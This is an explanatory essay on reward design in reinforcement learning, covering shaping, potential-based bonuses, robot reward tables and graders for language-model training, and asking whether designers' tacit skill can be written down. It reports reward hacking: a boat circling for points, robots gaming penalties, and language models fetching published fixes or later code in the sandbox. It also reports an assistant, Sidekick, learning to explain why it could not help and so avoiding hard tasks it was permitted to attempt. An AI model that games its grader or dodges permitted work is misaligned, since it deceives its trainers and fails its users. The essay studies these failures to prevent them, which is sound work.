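# Tacit Expertise in Reward Design and Whether It Can Be Made Explicit

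## Reward functions, reward hacking and tacit knowledge

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. A scoring rule assigns a number to what the system does, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that it scores higher. Researchers have used this method to train programs that play board games, robots that walk and, more recently, language models. Reward design is the job of writing the scoring rule. The people who are skilled at it mostly learned on the job and have written down little of what they know. Whether they could write it down, and whether anyone else could then use it, is disputed.

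### A robot on a grid

For example, a robot on a grid might have to reach one marked square. Its *state* is the square it stands on, and its *actions* are the four moves open to it. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state (or gives each action a probability). The *reward function* assigns a number to each move. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple reward function for this kind of task, which gives +10 for a move that reaches the goal and −1 for any other move.

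One attempt at the task is an *episode*, and the sum of its rewards is the *return*. From three moves away, the straight route earns −1, −1 and +10, a return of 8. A detour of five moves has a return of 6. The reward function has no explicit term for speed, but each extra move lowers the return by 1, so training will push the robot towards the short route.

Designers usually count later rewards for less. They choose a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 and compute

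G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the straight route has a return of −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2, and the detour has a return of about 3.1. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average return, since both the policy and the world may involve chance.

### Why designers add rewards along the way

The obvious reward for the grid is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. This specifies exactly what the designer wants, but it is hard to learn from because an untrained robot moves more or less at random. If the goal is ten moves away and the robot has four directions to choose from each time, the chance of making ten particular moves in a row is about one in a million. (The robot will sometimes reach the goal by wandering, but not often on a large grid.) Every failed attempt returns only zeros, which don't show which moves were better than others. *The Perils of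 Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason designers in practice replace such "sparse" rewards with "dense" ones, which are nonzero more often.

The usual way to do so is *reward shaping*, in which the designer adds rewards for intermediate steps. Suppose our designer keeps the +10 for the goal, drops the −1, and adds +1 for every move that brings the robot closer. There is no penalty for moving away. From three squares out, the straight route earns 1, 1 and 11. But the robot can also step forward, step back and step forward again, collecting a point on every second move for as long as the episode lasts. With γ = 0.9 and no time limit, the straight route is worth 10.8 and the shuffling about 5.3, so the robot should learn to go to the goal. With γ = 0.99, the values are 12.8 and about 50, so it should learn to shuffle instead.

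The reward function is identical in the two cases. Somebody who read only its code could not say whether it was a good one. (A restricted form called potential-based shaping, which would also charge the robot for stepping back, provably leaves the best policy as it was.)

### The task metric and the reward function

The designer of the grid robot cares about how often the robot arrives. This measure of success is the *task metric*, and it may differ substantially from the reward function. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods for automating reward design, illustrates the difference with a robot arm that should pick up a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. The reward function adds up three terms, for reaching, lifting and holding. The task metric is the share of test episodes with a successful two-second hold, so eight successes in ten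 give 0.8. An arm that only hovers near the cube collects some of the reward but scores 0 on the metric.

The paper traces this separation to Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto, who in 2009 distinguished the reward a system learns to maximise from the "fitness" by which its designer judges it. In symbols, the designer is looking for

R* ∈ argmax over R of E[F(A_M(R))]

which is easiest to read from the inside out. R is a candidate reward function. A_M(R) is the policy that the learning procedure A produces when it trains in the environment M (the simulated world) under that reward. F is the task metric, E takes the average over chance, and R* is a reward whose trained policy does best. So the best reward need not look like the metric at all. And in general the only sure way to find out how good a candidate is, is to train a policy under it, which can take hours or days of computing.

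In practice, designers therefore propose a reward, train a policy, judge its behaviour, revise the reward and repeat, a process the literature calls *iterative reward design*. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* records its nickname, "graduate student descent". Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. To judge the behaviour, a designer can read the task metric or watch *rollouts*, which are recorded runs of the trained policy.

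The metric itself can fail to capture what the designer wants. In the cube example, an arm that jerks about the whole time may still complete the hold and score full marks for completion, though a person watching might give it two out of five for doing the job naturally. Some tasks have no settled metric. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists what a measure of good driving might have to cover: progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on pedestrians, cyclists and the climate. Somebody has to turn all of these into numbers and combine them into one. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether that number matches the interests of the people it is supposed to serve.

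### The boat race

In the best-known case of a reward going wrong, described by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent (a system that acts) was trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The goal, "as understood by most humans", is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, but not for progress round the course. OpenAI trained the agent on the score, assuming that the score would reflect the goal of finishing.

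The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for the moment they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track. On average, it scored 20 percent higher than human players.

This is *reward hacking*, which means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend and would reject. The definition includes the designer's rejection because a system can also do something unintended that the designer would be delighted by, such as finding a faster racing line nobody had thought of. The training itself worked, since the agent became very good at getting points.

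DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from racing to circling, the same kind of failure as the shuffling robot on the grid. That seems right as a description of the mathematics. In OpenAI's account, though, the lab used the score that came with the game rather than writing a shaping term of its own, and the mistake was an assumption about that score. Anyone who saw only the score would have concluded that the agent raced better than a human, but watching a few seconds of a rollout would have corrected them. A person who noticed beforehand that the targets come back, and that three of them lie within one turning circle, could have worked out the problem on paper. Experienced designers are supposed to be good at noticing such details.

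When the learner is a language model, the reward is the score that a *grader* gives its answer or action. The grader may be a test suite, some other program, or a second model that applies a written list of criteria (a *rubric*). The same gap can exist here, since code can pass every test without doing what the user asked for.

### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called this kind of knowledge *tacit*. His *The Tacit Dimension* (reissued in 2009) starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can recognize a familiar face among a million but usually cannot say how.

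Polanyi's *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966) illustrates this with cycling. To correct a lean, the rider must steer into a curve on the side of the lean, with a radius proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. This rule states explicitly how to stay upright, but it doesn't help a person learn to ride. Similarly, medical students struggle for weeks before they can see the true shapes in X-rays of the lung, and no description can replace the practice. Manuals do help some learners. Polanyi's learner driver memorises one, works out at the wheel what each sentence refers to, and eventually drives with the text at the back of his mind. But the manual helps only because he connects its words to the car and practises. Polanyi concludes that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge.

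At full strength, that conclusion would settle the dispute about reward design too easily, because no document about anything could then count as wholly explicit. The sociologist Harry Collins offers a more usable approach, which classifies tacit knowledge by why it is tacit. He came to the subject through visits in the 1970s to six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser, which American laboratories already had working. Written instructions existed, but in a passage that *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes, Collins reports that no scientist succeeded with written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had got something essential from personal contact. One important detail was the inductance of a lead at the top of the device. Some builders got it right by copying a design with a short lead, without knowing why it should be short. A reward designer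 who reuses a coefficient from an old project because "it worked last time" is doing much the same.

Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, distinguishes three kinds.

*Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. It may go unsaid because the holder is keeping a secret or because, as Collins puts it in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, it never occurs to the holder that you need to be told. Reward design has plenty of this knowledge. A discount factor or a rule for ending an episode can be put into words, yet when Knox and colleagues set out to characterise fully the reward functions and task set-ups of ten papers on autonomous driving, they typically had to correspond in detail with the papers' authors.

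*Somatic* tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do but we cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. It fits reward design only loosely, because writing a reward function is not a physical skill. The closest example is probably an eye for movement. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the authors rated clips of trained policies, including simulated humanoids that had learned to walk or crawl by flailing. On the humanoid tasks, 70 of 73 ratings for naturalness were the lowest possible, and the raters reported high confidence every time. They could see at once that the movement was wrong, but it would be much harder for them to write down the rule they were applying.

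*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living in one. Standard examples are the rules of a language and the part of cycling that involves getting through traffic. Collins also gives the example of a master baker. A machine could take over much of the baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. Reward design for driving also depends on collective tacit knowledge. Knox and colleagues point out that values, preferences and driving culture may differ substantially from region to region. A designer who sets a number for the gap a car must leave when it merges has specified an answer for one place, without capturing what drivers elsewhere know about when that gap would be rude or dangerous.

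Collins holds that relational and somatic knowledge can in principle be made explicit, but that collective knowledge cannot, as far as anyone can foresee. He adds that the three usually occur together and feel alike to someone who lacks them, because people acquire each by spending time with someone who has it. So when a beginner cannot write a working reward function without an expert at hand, it is hard to tell whether they lack a judgement that no document could convey or a few facts that nobody thought to publish.

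### What would count as making it explicit

People mean different things by "explicit". Collins's book lists four: someone may elaborate a piece of knowledge, transform it, mechanise it or explain it. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that he runs together a person's knowledge and the task the person performs. A robot with very fast reactions might ride a bicycle by Polanyi's formula, and for Collins this makes that aspect of riding a little less tacit. The objection is that the human rider knows exactly what she knew before. On the philosophical point the objection looks sound. For an engineer who only needs the bicycle ridden, the robot may be enough, and so it is worth keeping the possible achievements apart. Three tests do this for reward design:

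- The *novice test*: a person without the experience, given the document, writes rewards that work as well as an expert's.
- The *program test*: a program writes rewards, or catches faulty ones, as well as an expert does.
- The *transfer test*: what worked on one task also works on a new one, without an expert to adapt it.

Polanyi's formula fails the novice test but might pass the program test. A finished reward function for lifting a cube is fully explicit, because it is code that anyone can run, but it fails the transfer test if it does not help the person who next has to write a reward for opening a drawer.

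"As well as an expert" has to be judged by the task metric and by what people see in the rollouts, not by the return, since the boat in the lagoon earned a high return. The program test also requires checking what people supplied before the program started. If an expert chose the metric, wrote the task description and built the environment, part of the expertise went into that work, and the program's success does not show that anyone has made that part explicit.

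## The view that reward design is a craft learned by practice

Robotics researchers often publish their reward functions in full, including the coefficients. People who regard reward design as a craft think that even a complete reward function leaves out the skill needed to design it. A published reward comes after many failed ones, and on this view the skill lies in knowing why each one failed and what to change next. Designers learn it by training policies and watching them fail, preferably alongside someone who has done it before. Going through one real reward term by term shows why people hold this view.

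### Nine terms for a walking robot

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the four-legged robot ANYmal to walk over slopes, stairs and obstacles in simulation, then ran the policy on the real robot. The robot has to follow a commanded velocity and heading. Its reward is a weighted sum of nine terms.

| Term | What it measures | Weight |
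|---|---|---|
| Velocity tracking | φ(error in forward and sideways velocity) | 1 |
| Turn tracking | φ(error in turning rate) | 0.5 |
| Vertical velocity | −(up-and-down velocity)² | 4 |
| Roll and pitch | −(rate of tipping sideways or forwards)² | 0.05 |
| Joint motion | −(joint accelerations)² − (joint velocities)² | 0.001 |
| Joint torques | −(torques)² | 0.00002 |
| Action rate | −(rate of change of the joint targets)² | 0.25 |
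| Collisions | −(number of collisions) | 0.001 |
| Feet air time | sum over the feet of (seconds in the air − 0.5) | 2 |

The function φ(x) = exp(−|x|²/0.25) equals 1 when there is no error and falls towards 0 as the error grows. Rudin and colleagues multiply every weight by the length of a time step, 0.02 seconds, so the weights are in points per second.

The purpose of each term is easy to state. The two tracking terms define the task. The next two discourage bouncing and wobbling, and the penalties on joints, torques and changes of target make the motion smoother. The collision term counts knocks to the knees and shins. The air-time term encourages longer steps, mainly because they look better.

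The weights are harder to explain. The torque weight is only 0.00002, but it multiplies the squares of the torques, which are large numbers. If each of the robot's twelve joints exerts, for illustration, 20 newton-metres, the penalty is 12 × 400 × 0.00002, or about 0.1 points a second, a tenth of the reward for perfect velocity tracking. A weight is therefore hard to judge until you know the typical size of the quantity it multiplies, which you learn by running the robot.

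If the command is to walk straight ahead at 1 metre per second, a robot that stands still gets 0.02 for velocity, since φ(1) = e⁻⁴, and the full 0.5 for turning, because it is not told to turn and doesn't. That is 0.52 points a second with almost no penalties. A perfect walker gets 1.5 minus its penalties. Walking therefore scores higher than standing still only if it adds less than about 0.98 a second in penalties, and a torque weight ten times too high could use up nearly all of that margin. The shape of φ adds to the problem, because speeding up from a standstill to 0.2 metres per second raises the velocity reward only from 0.02 to 0.08.

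This may be what happened in the case described in *Legged robots stand still despite the rewards of tracking linear and angular velocities*, a GitHub discussion. A user had copied the ANYmal robot's reward functions to a different robot, the solo12, which fell several times and from then on tended to stand still. The user did not understand why the robot wouldn't move when it was rewarded for following velocity commands.

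The air-time term is also easy to get wrong. It penalizes short steps and rewards long ones, but the printed formula doesn't specify when. Taken literally, the formula penalizes the robot for every foot on the ground at every time step. *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking* (2024) uses a similar term with an extra factor that makes it count only at touchdown, which is presumably the intention here too. The paper also gives this term a much larger weight than the others because it is the only one that applies so rarely.

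In another GitHub discussion, *How to tune feet_air_time weight for reward*, a user had a quadruped that worked on real hardware but barely lifted its feet. After the user added an air-time reward, the robot did not learn to step at all, whatever threshold or weight the user tried. One plausible cause is that an untrained robot takes short steps, loses points at every landing, and can avoid the loss by never lifting a foot. If so, raising the weight was a mistake because it also raised the penalty for short steps.

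Rudin and colleagues' robot also always learned to trot, but it often dragged a leg or held its body too high or too low. They fixed these faults by tuning the reward weights, but did not record which weights they changed or by how much. The tuned reward then worked unchanged on two variants of ANYmal. For the Unitree A1, which weighs a quarter as much, they reduced the torque penalties and made other changes. For Cassie, a two-legged robot, they added a reward for standing on one foot.

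Five years later, *Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) used much the same terms on seven robots. Its torque weight for the A1 is twenty times higher than for ANYmal. That makes sense because the A1 is lighter and uses smaller torques, but then it is hard to see why Rudin and colleagues gave the A1 the lower weight. The collision weight on ANYmal, relative to the weight on velocity tracking, is a thousand times what it was in 2021. Marco Hutter of ETH Zurich is an author of both papers. Perhaps other differences in the set-up explain the changes, or perhaps one of the tables contains a misprint, but a reader can't tell from the tables alone.

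### The usual moves

Designers rarely write all the terms at once. *Tutorial 6*, a guide on the forum of the robot maker Menlo, advises starting with the task terms, then adding others in response to what the robot does. Menlo's *Reward Design* describes such terms in the reward for a humanoid called Asimov. They include a penalty on foot forces above about 350 newtons to prevent stomping, an air-time reward to prevent shuffling, and extra stability penalties because Asimov stands with its feet unusually close together. Many of the reward's other terms came from open-source work on other humanoids.

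On the size of terms, the documentation of a robot-training package, LeggedGym-Ex's *Troubleshooting Guide*, gives typical weights of 0.1 to 2.0 and warns against values like 100. Yet *Agile But Safe* (2024) charges its robot 100 points for a collision, and Sabatini and colleagues charge their humanoids 200 for a fall. The guide's advice suits terms that pay at every step. A fall happens at most once per episode, and 200 points is what a humanoid earns from four seconds of perfect velocity tracking. A designer with some experience would see this without thinking about it, but a beginner who took the guide at its word would not. (A penalty for falling can also be too high, since the surest way not to fall is not to walk.)

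A reward table can also include terms that don't matter. *Acrobotics* (2025) tested a quadruped's reward by removing terms. The penalties on torque and on abrupt changes of action were crucial. Removing the penalty on *changes* in torque made no significant difference to performance, possibly because its coefficient was a million times smaller than the coefficient on changes of action.

Time penalties push a robot to finish sooner, but they interact with the rule for ending an episode. In a post on Nvidia's developer forum, *Train Custom Robot Dog with RL Locomotio*, a user describes a reward curve that climbed from very low to about zero, as if the robot were learning, while the average episode shrank to almost nothing because the robot thrashed its legs, hit the ground and triggered a reset. If the penalties at each step outweigh the rewards, as they easily can for an untrained robot, it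 gets the best return within its reach, about zero, by ending the episode at once. *Agile But Safe* uses a narrower penalty against wasting time, which applies only when the robot stands still, far from its goal and facing the wrong way.

Episodes that end because time is up need different treatment from those that end in a fall. Part of the learning algorithm, the *critic*, predicts future reward. Rudin and colleagues' robot has no clock among its inputs, so the critic cannot predict when a 20-second episode will end, and its predictions get worse if the algorithm treats that moment as the end of all reward. Rudin and colleagues instead added the critic's estimate of the reward that would have followed, which raised the total reward by roughly 10 to 20 percent. They found that popular software did not distinguish between the two kinds of ending.

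An energy penalty can become a reward if the designer forgets to take an absolute value. The power a motor delivers is torque times joint velocity, which is negative when something pushes the joint backwards, so subtracting it raises the reward. *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* (2022) therefore penalises the absolute value of the power, so that the robot cannot gain reward from errors in how the simulator models contact.

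### Catching a hack

The most basic method is to watch rollouts. A dragging leg is obvious on video but may barely lower the reward. Sabatini and colleagues note that on one humanoid, the Unitree G1, high final rewards did not always mean natural movement, and they suggest revisiting the reward.

A curve of the total return is much less useful, because training tends to raise the return whether or not the robot does the task. Designers learn more from plotting each term separately. Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* gives an example from video games in which an agent had to reach a goal behind two walls. Its shortest path scraped along them, which would look wrong in a game character, so the researchers added a style reward for keeping away from walls. Nothing changed when this reward had too little weight, but when it had too much, the agent went to the point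 farthest from any wall and ignored the goal. A single curve can hide this second failure, but separate plots show the style reward rising while the task reward stays poor. A term that stays at exactly zero may also point to a fault in the simulated robot, such as a foot whose contacts never register.

The task metric is another check. Rudin and colleagues counted how often the robot crossed a stretch of terrain without its body touching anything, and found nearly 100 percent success on stairs with steps up to 20 centimetres. Even with such a metric, it still helps to watch the robots. On slopes steeper than 25 degrees, they could no longer climb but had some success getting down by sliding.

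Designers also learn to distrust sudden jumps in the return. The return can jump because a robot has just learned to balance or because it has just found a flaw in the simulator, so designers use the jump to decide which rollouts to watch.

### Building a task for a language model

For an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use training environments for language models. Builders produce a task, which consists of a prompt and a grader, and a sandbox, the closed-off set of files and tools the model can use. For a typical coding task, the builder takes a software project as it stood before somebody fixed a bug, then writes a prompt asking the model to fix it and a grader that runs the project's tests.

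According to one researcher, a model may look up a published solution instead of solving the task, or it may open later versions of the project that already contain the fix, if the builder has left them in the sandbox. The builder can delete those versions and block web access, but then has to find out what the model tries next. The founder of one environment company says it takes "many many iterations" to check a grader against reward hacking. *RL Environments and Simulators*, an outline by AI Engineer, lists some of the standard precautions: restoring the same starting conditions, protecting the score and the evidence behind it, and testing the environment independently.

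The task must also be neither too easy nor too hard. The training method compares several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if all of them pass or all fail. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A rate of zero could mean that the task is difficult or that it is impossible, and one way to check is to have another person try to solve it blind. A builder might retire the task when the pass rate reaches around 70 percent.

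Graders can also fail good answers. *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026) works through a grader for a model that pulls the date, province and other details out of military press releases. An answer in the wrong format scores zero, and any other answer scores the fraction of fields that match a reference. But 197 of the 4,822 reference records spell the province Paktia as "Paktya", so a model that spells it the usual way loses credit on those records. The remedy is to accept a list of alternative spellings and to check separately that the province exists. That check uses an outside list because the reference data contains places that aren't provinces.

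People find both kinds of fault by reading transcripts, which record the prompt, every action, every result and the final answer, and judging whether each attempt deserved its score. High-scoring attempts may contain hacks, and low-scoring ones may contain correct answers that the grader missed. The same post discusses Sidekick, Shopify's assistant for merchants, which learned to explain why it couldn't help instead of attempting hard tasks. Also, when asked to find customers whose account status was "enabled", it searched for customers *tagged* "enabled". That query looks reasonable unless you know how Shopify stores its data. The post doesn't establish how Shopify caught this, and offers only the inference that someone must have been looking at the data.

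Barber and Denain's interviewees valued domain knowledge and skill at prompting more than training in machine learning. One thought that a very heavy user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, might be a better judge of what models can and can't do than an AI researcher. Making Mind's *Building Reinforcement Learning (RL) Gyms to Shape Agent Learning with Jason Laster* (2026), an interview with an engineer at Amazon's AGI Lab, emphasizes copying every quirk of a real website. People know such quirks from using the site.

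### Why this might resist writing

Much of the knowledge in these examples concerns one robot, one simulator or one company's database. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Rewards* says reward design is hard partly because it requires deep knowledge of the environment. General advice has exceptions, such as the fall penalty of 200, and recognising them takes the kind of experience that the advice was meant to replace.

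Holders of the craft view also argue that designers learn by changing a weight, seeing what the robot does and slowly acquiring a sense of which faults go with which reward terms. If so, the 92% of practitioners in Booth and colleagues' survey who reported working by trial and error were also learning this skill. Faster simulation makes this easier. Rudin and colleagues cut the training time for rough terrain to under twenty minutes, so a designer can now try in a day what used to take weeks.

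Designers also recognise faults that they could not have listed. Microsoft Research argues that it is much easier to recognise a style of movement than to describe it mathematically, so its system asks designers to choose between pairs of clips, and a neural network learns a style reward from their choices. Fifty comparisons were enough in the navigation task, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers measured style by the average distance to the nearest wall, which a designer could have written as a formula. The argument is more convincing for a style such as a natural walk, for which nobody has a formula.

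Collins's study of the TEA laser, *The TEA Set* (1974), is the classic evidence that written sources can fail to convey working knowledge. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser, a gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure, in 1970, and nobody in the study built a working one from written sources alone. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained that somebody working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, which left the crucial lead to the top electrode too long. Visitors to a successful laboratory had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor up close to the electrode.

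The experts did not fully understand their own lasers either. One told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how the device worked. A laboratory with a working laser passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One group found this impossibly difficult. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. A table of reward weights is much like that circuit diagram, and the precise but useless coefficients in *Acrobotics* somewhat resemble the precisely specified electrodes.

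### Not yet written, or impossible to write

The obvious reply is that all of this shows only that people have not written the knowledge down, not that they cannot. The length of a lead and the rule about time-outs can each be stated in one sentence. Collins allows for this. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001) defines tacit knowledge as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on in person but that "cannot be, or have not been, set out" in words, formulas or diagrams. It includes secrets, things the expert never thought to mention, and habits whose importance nobody has noticed. Such habits often become explicit as the science improves. The other two of his five kinds are harder to write down: information that has to be shown because words, diagrams and photographs cannot convey it, and abilities, such as speaking one's native language grammatically, that might never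 be describable.

Concealment probably explains much of why knowledge of reward design for language models goes unpublished. Barber and Denain describe a market that operates largely in secret, and one reason companies build environments in-house is to keep their training priorities confidential. Collins's laser builders were also guarded about what they shared. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

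Attempts to write this knowledge down have partly succeeded. The 2022 energy penalty is accompanied by an explanation of why it uses an absolute value. *FT-WBC* (2026) includes a reward table that describes the function of each term. *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024) also gives principles for adjusting the weights. Imitating a reference motion should carry the most weight at first, and completing the task should carry the most once the robot has the basic skill and starts to receive varied commands. With such adjustments, nearly the same weights worked for several skills, and the main exceptions were skills in which the robot leaves the ground. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that every task needs its own unwritten knowledge, though all the skills were for the same kind of robot.

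It is an open question how far fuller instructions could have helped the laser builders. A footnote in Collins's 1974 paper describes a later, unusually detailed article on the TEA laser, with scale drawings, manufacturers' part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. An American laboratory set out to build a laser from it. Its members first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct, and after the call they decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. When Collins wrote, nobody knew whether the laser would work.

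For reward design, the reply is convincing about faults that somebody has already met, but less convincing about faults that nobody has seen yet. Once a designer has seen a robot end its episodes early to escape penalties, they can warn the next designer in a sentence. A designer who notices that something is off about a new robot's gait, or that a query looks right but searches the wrong field, can usually write down afterwards what was wrong, but it is much less clear whether anyone can write down how to notice it.

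## The view that reward design can be written down as principles and checks

A designer can predict some faults that nobody has seen yet, because they follow from the arithmetic of the reward. For example, a few lines of addition show, before any training, that the grid robot earns more by shuffling than by arriving. People who think reward design can be written down want to use this kind of reasoning as far as possible. They have a general rule about what to reward, a theorem about which bonuses are harmless, and a list of checks that a reviewer can mostly carry out on paper.

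### Outcomes, not means

Two standard textbooks give a rule for reward design that Knox and colleagues shorten to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". In a passage that Knox and colleagues quote, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig advise that "it is better to design performance metrics according to what one actually wants" than to build in an idea of how to get it. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto agree, and add that a designer who knows something about how to do the task should put that knowledge into the learner's initial policy or value estimates rather than into the reward.

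In driving, reaching the destination and hitting nobody are outcomes, while staying in one lane is a means. A car penalized for changing lanes may drive more smoothly most of the time, but it is also penalized for moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room.

Knox's lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* compares three rewards for a robot that should reach a goal on a grid in as few moves as possible. The first subtracts 1 point for every move, which measures the outcome directly. The second adds 1 point for each move towards the goal, which can lead to the same shuffling as before. The third subtracts 1 point for every move that does not approach the goal. It produces the right behaviour, but unlike the first, it requires the designer to work out correctly which moves lead to the goal, and it stops working if the goal moves.

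Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes a simulated bicycle that learned to balance after about 500 falls, with a penalty for falling over as its only feedback. Randløv points out that the trainer doesn't need to know the right action and only has to say which states are good and which to avoid. Somebody who knew only the rules of chess could in principle train a program to play it.

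An agent learning to balance a bicycle gets feedback on failure within seconds. When the agent must also reach a distant goal, rewards become sparse again, which tempts designers to add shaping.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated bicycle to balance and ride to a particular place at the same time. They gave it a bonus for progress towards the goal but no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in a loop, collecting the bonus each time around.

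The idea of shaping comes from animal training, where this problem is easier to avoid. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) use the example of a dog learning to fetch slippers. The trainer first rewards it for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. The trainer can stop rewarding closet visits once the dog has mastered them, but a fixed reward function continues to reward them.

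The bicycle can earn more by circling than by reaching the goal. Suppose the goal is five moves away and pays 10 points, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and every move that brings the bicycle closer earns 1 point. Riding straight to the goal is worth 14.5 points. The bicycle can also ride a circle of four moves, going one move towards the goal, one sideways, one away from the goal, and one sideways back to where it began. Sideways moves leave the distance unchanged, so each circle earns only 1 point. But the bicycle can repeat the circle forever, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.99⁴), or 25.4 points.

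Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out what form a bonus must take to be harmless. The designer picks a function Φ, the *potential*, which gives every state a number. States that seem closer to success should get higher numbers. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Roughly speaking, the bicycle gains points when it moves to a better state and pays them back when it moves to a worse one.

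The proof that this is harmless is short. Write s₀ for the starting state, s₁ for the state after one move, and so on, and discount the extra rewards in the usual way. Their total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The second bracket also contributes +γ²Φ(s₂), which the third cancels, and so on down the line. (Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum.) After T moves, only two terms are left:

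γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first of these terms is 0 if the episode ends in a state where the designer has set Φ to 0. If the episode never ends, the term shrinks towards 0 with γᵀ, as long as γ is below 1 and Φ stays within bounds. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the episode started. Every policy's return from that start therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

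For the bicycle, let Φ be minus the number of moves left to the goal, so it is −5 at the start and 0 at the goal. The four moves of the circle now earn extra rewards of 1.04, 0.04, −0.95 and 0.05. If the circle is repeated forever, the discounted sum of these rewards is exactly 5, the same as for the extra rewards on the straight ride.

| Reward | Straight to the goal | Circling for ever |
|---|---|---|
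| Goal reward only | 9.6 | 0 |
| Plus 1 point for each approaching move | 14.5 | 25.4 |
| Plus the potential-based bonus | 14.6 | 5.0 |

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward without this form can change the best policy in some environment. A designer who uses one therefore needs to know more about the specific environment. They traced some well-known shaping "bugs" to bonuses of other forms, and gave methods for building Φ from distances or subgoals. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterised the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

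Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is also harmless. Knox warns that adding the same number to every reward is usually not harmless in tasks that end when the agent succeeds or fails. If a designer adds 2 to a reward of −1 per move, the robot earns 1 point per move and does best by staying away from the goal.

### What the theorem leaves to the designer

A designer can still apply the formula wrongly. Φ has to be 0 in *every* state where an episode can end, and for a bicycle that includes lying on the ground. If Φ is a positive score for closeness and the designer doesn't set it to 0 after a fall, a bicycle that falls just short of the goal keeps most of the bonus. Knox adds that people often overlook the theorem's assumptions that the learner is "tabular" (it stores a separate entry for every state, where modern systems use a neural network) and that the task is "proper"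 (roughly, that episodes eventually end). The theorem also covers only which policy is best, not whether training will find it.

A designer can learn all of this from a page of instructions, but the theorem doesn't help with choosing the original reward. It preserves the best policy for whatever reward the designer started with, including a bad one. If OpenAI had added a potential-based bonus to the CoastRunners score, circling in the lagoon would still have beaten finishing the race by the same margin.

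The theorem also doesn't show how to choose Φ. Any bounded function is safe, including one that is 0 everywhere and does nothing. The other extreme is the *value function*, which gives each state the return that the best policy would earn from there. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* point out that if Φ is the value function, every state in the modified problem has a value of zero. The learner then no longer has to look ahead, because the next reward alone shows whether a move was good. But anyone who already had the value function wouldn't need to train anything, so in practice Φ is a guess. Distance to the goal is a good guess in an open field, but if there is a wall in the way, it will draw the learner to the wall and slow it down.

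Eric Wiewiora proved in 2003 that potential-based shaping is equivalent to giving the learner Φ as its initial value estimates, at least for simple learners that store their estimates in a table. Sutton and Barto list initial value estimates among the places where knowledge of how to do the task belongs. The designer therefore still needs such knowledge, but the theorem provides a way to use it in which a mistake slows training without changing the goal. This helps designers who are unsure of their hunches.

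Most published rewards for robots don't use the potential-based form. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts it with "direct" shaping, which rewards the robot at every step for how good its current state is, whereas a potential-based term rewards improvement. The velocity terms in the ANYmal reward are direct. One could argue that they aren't shaping, since following the commanded velocity is the task, but that argument is harder to make for the bonus for time in the air.

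### Auditing a reward on paper

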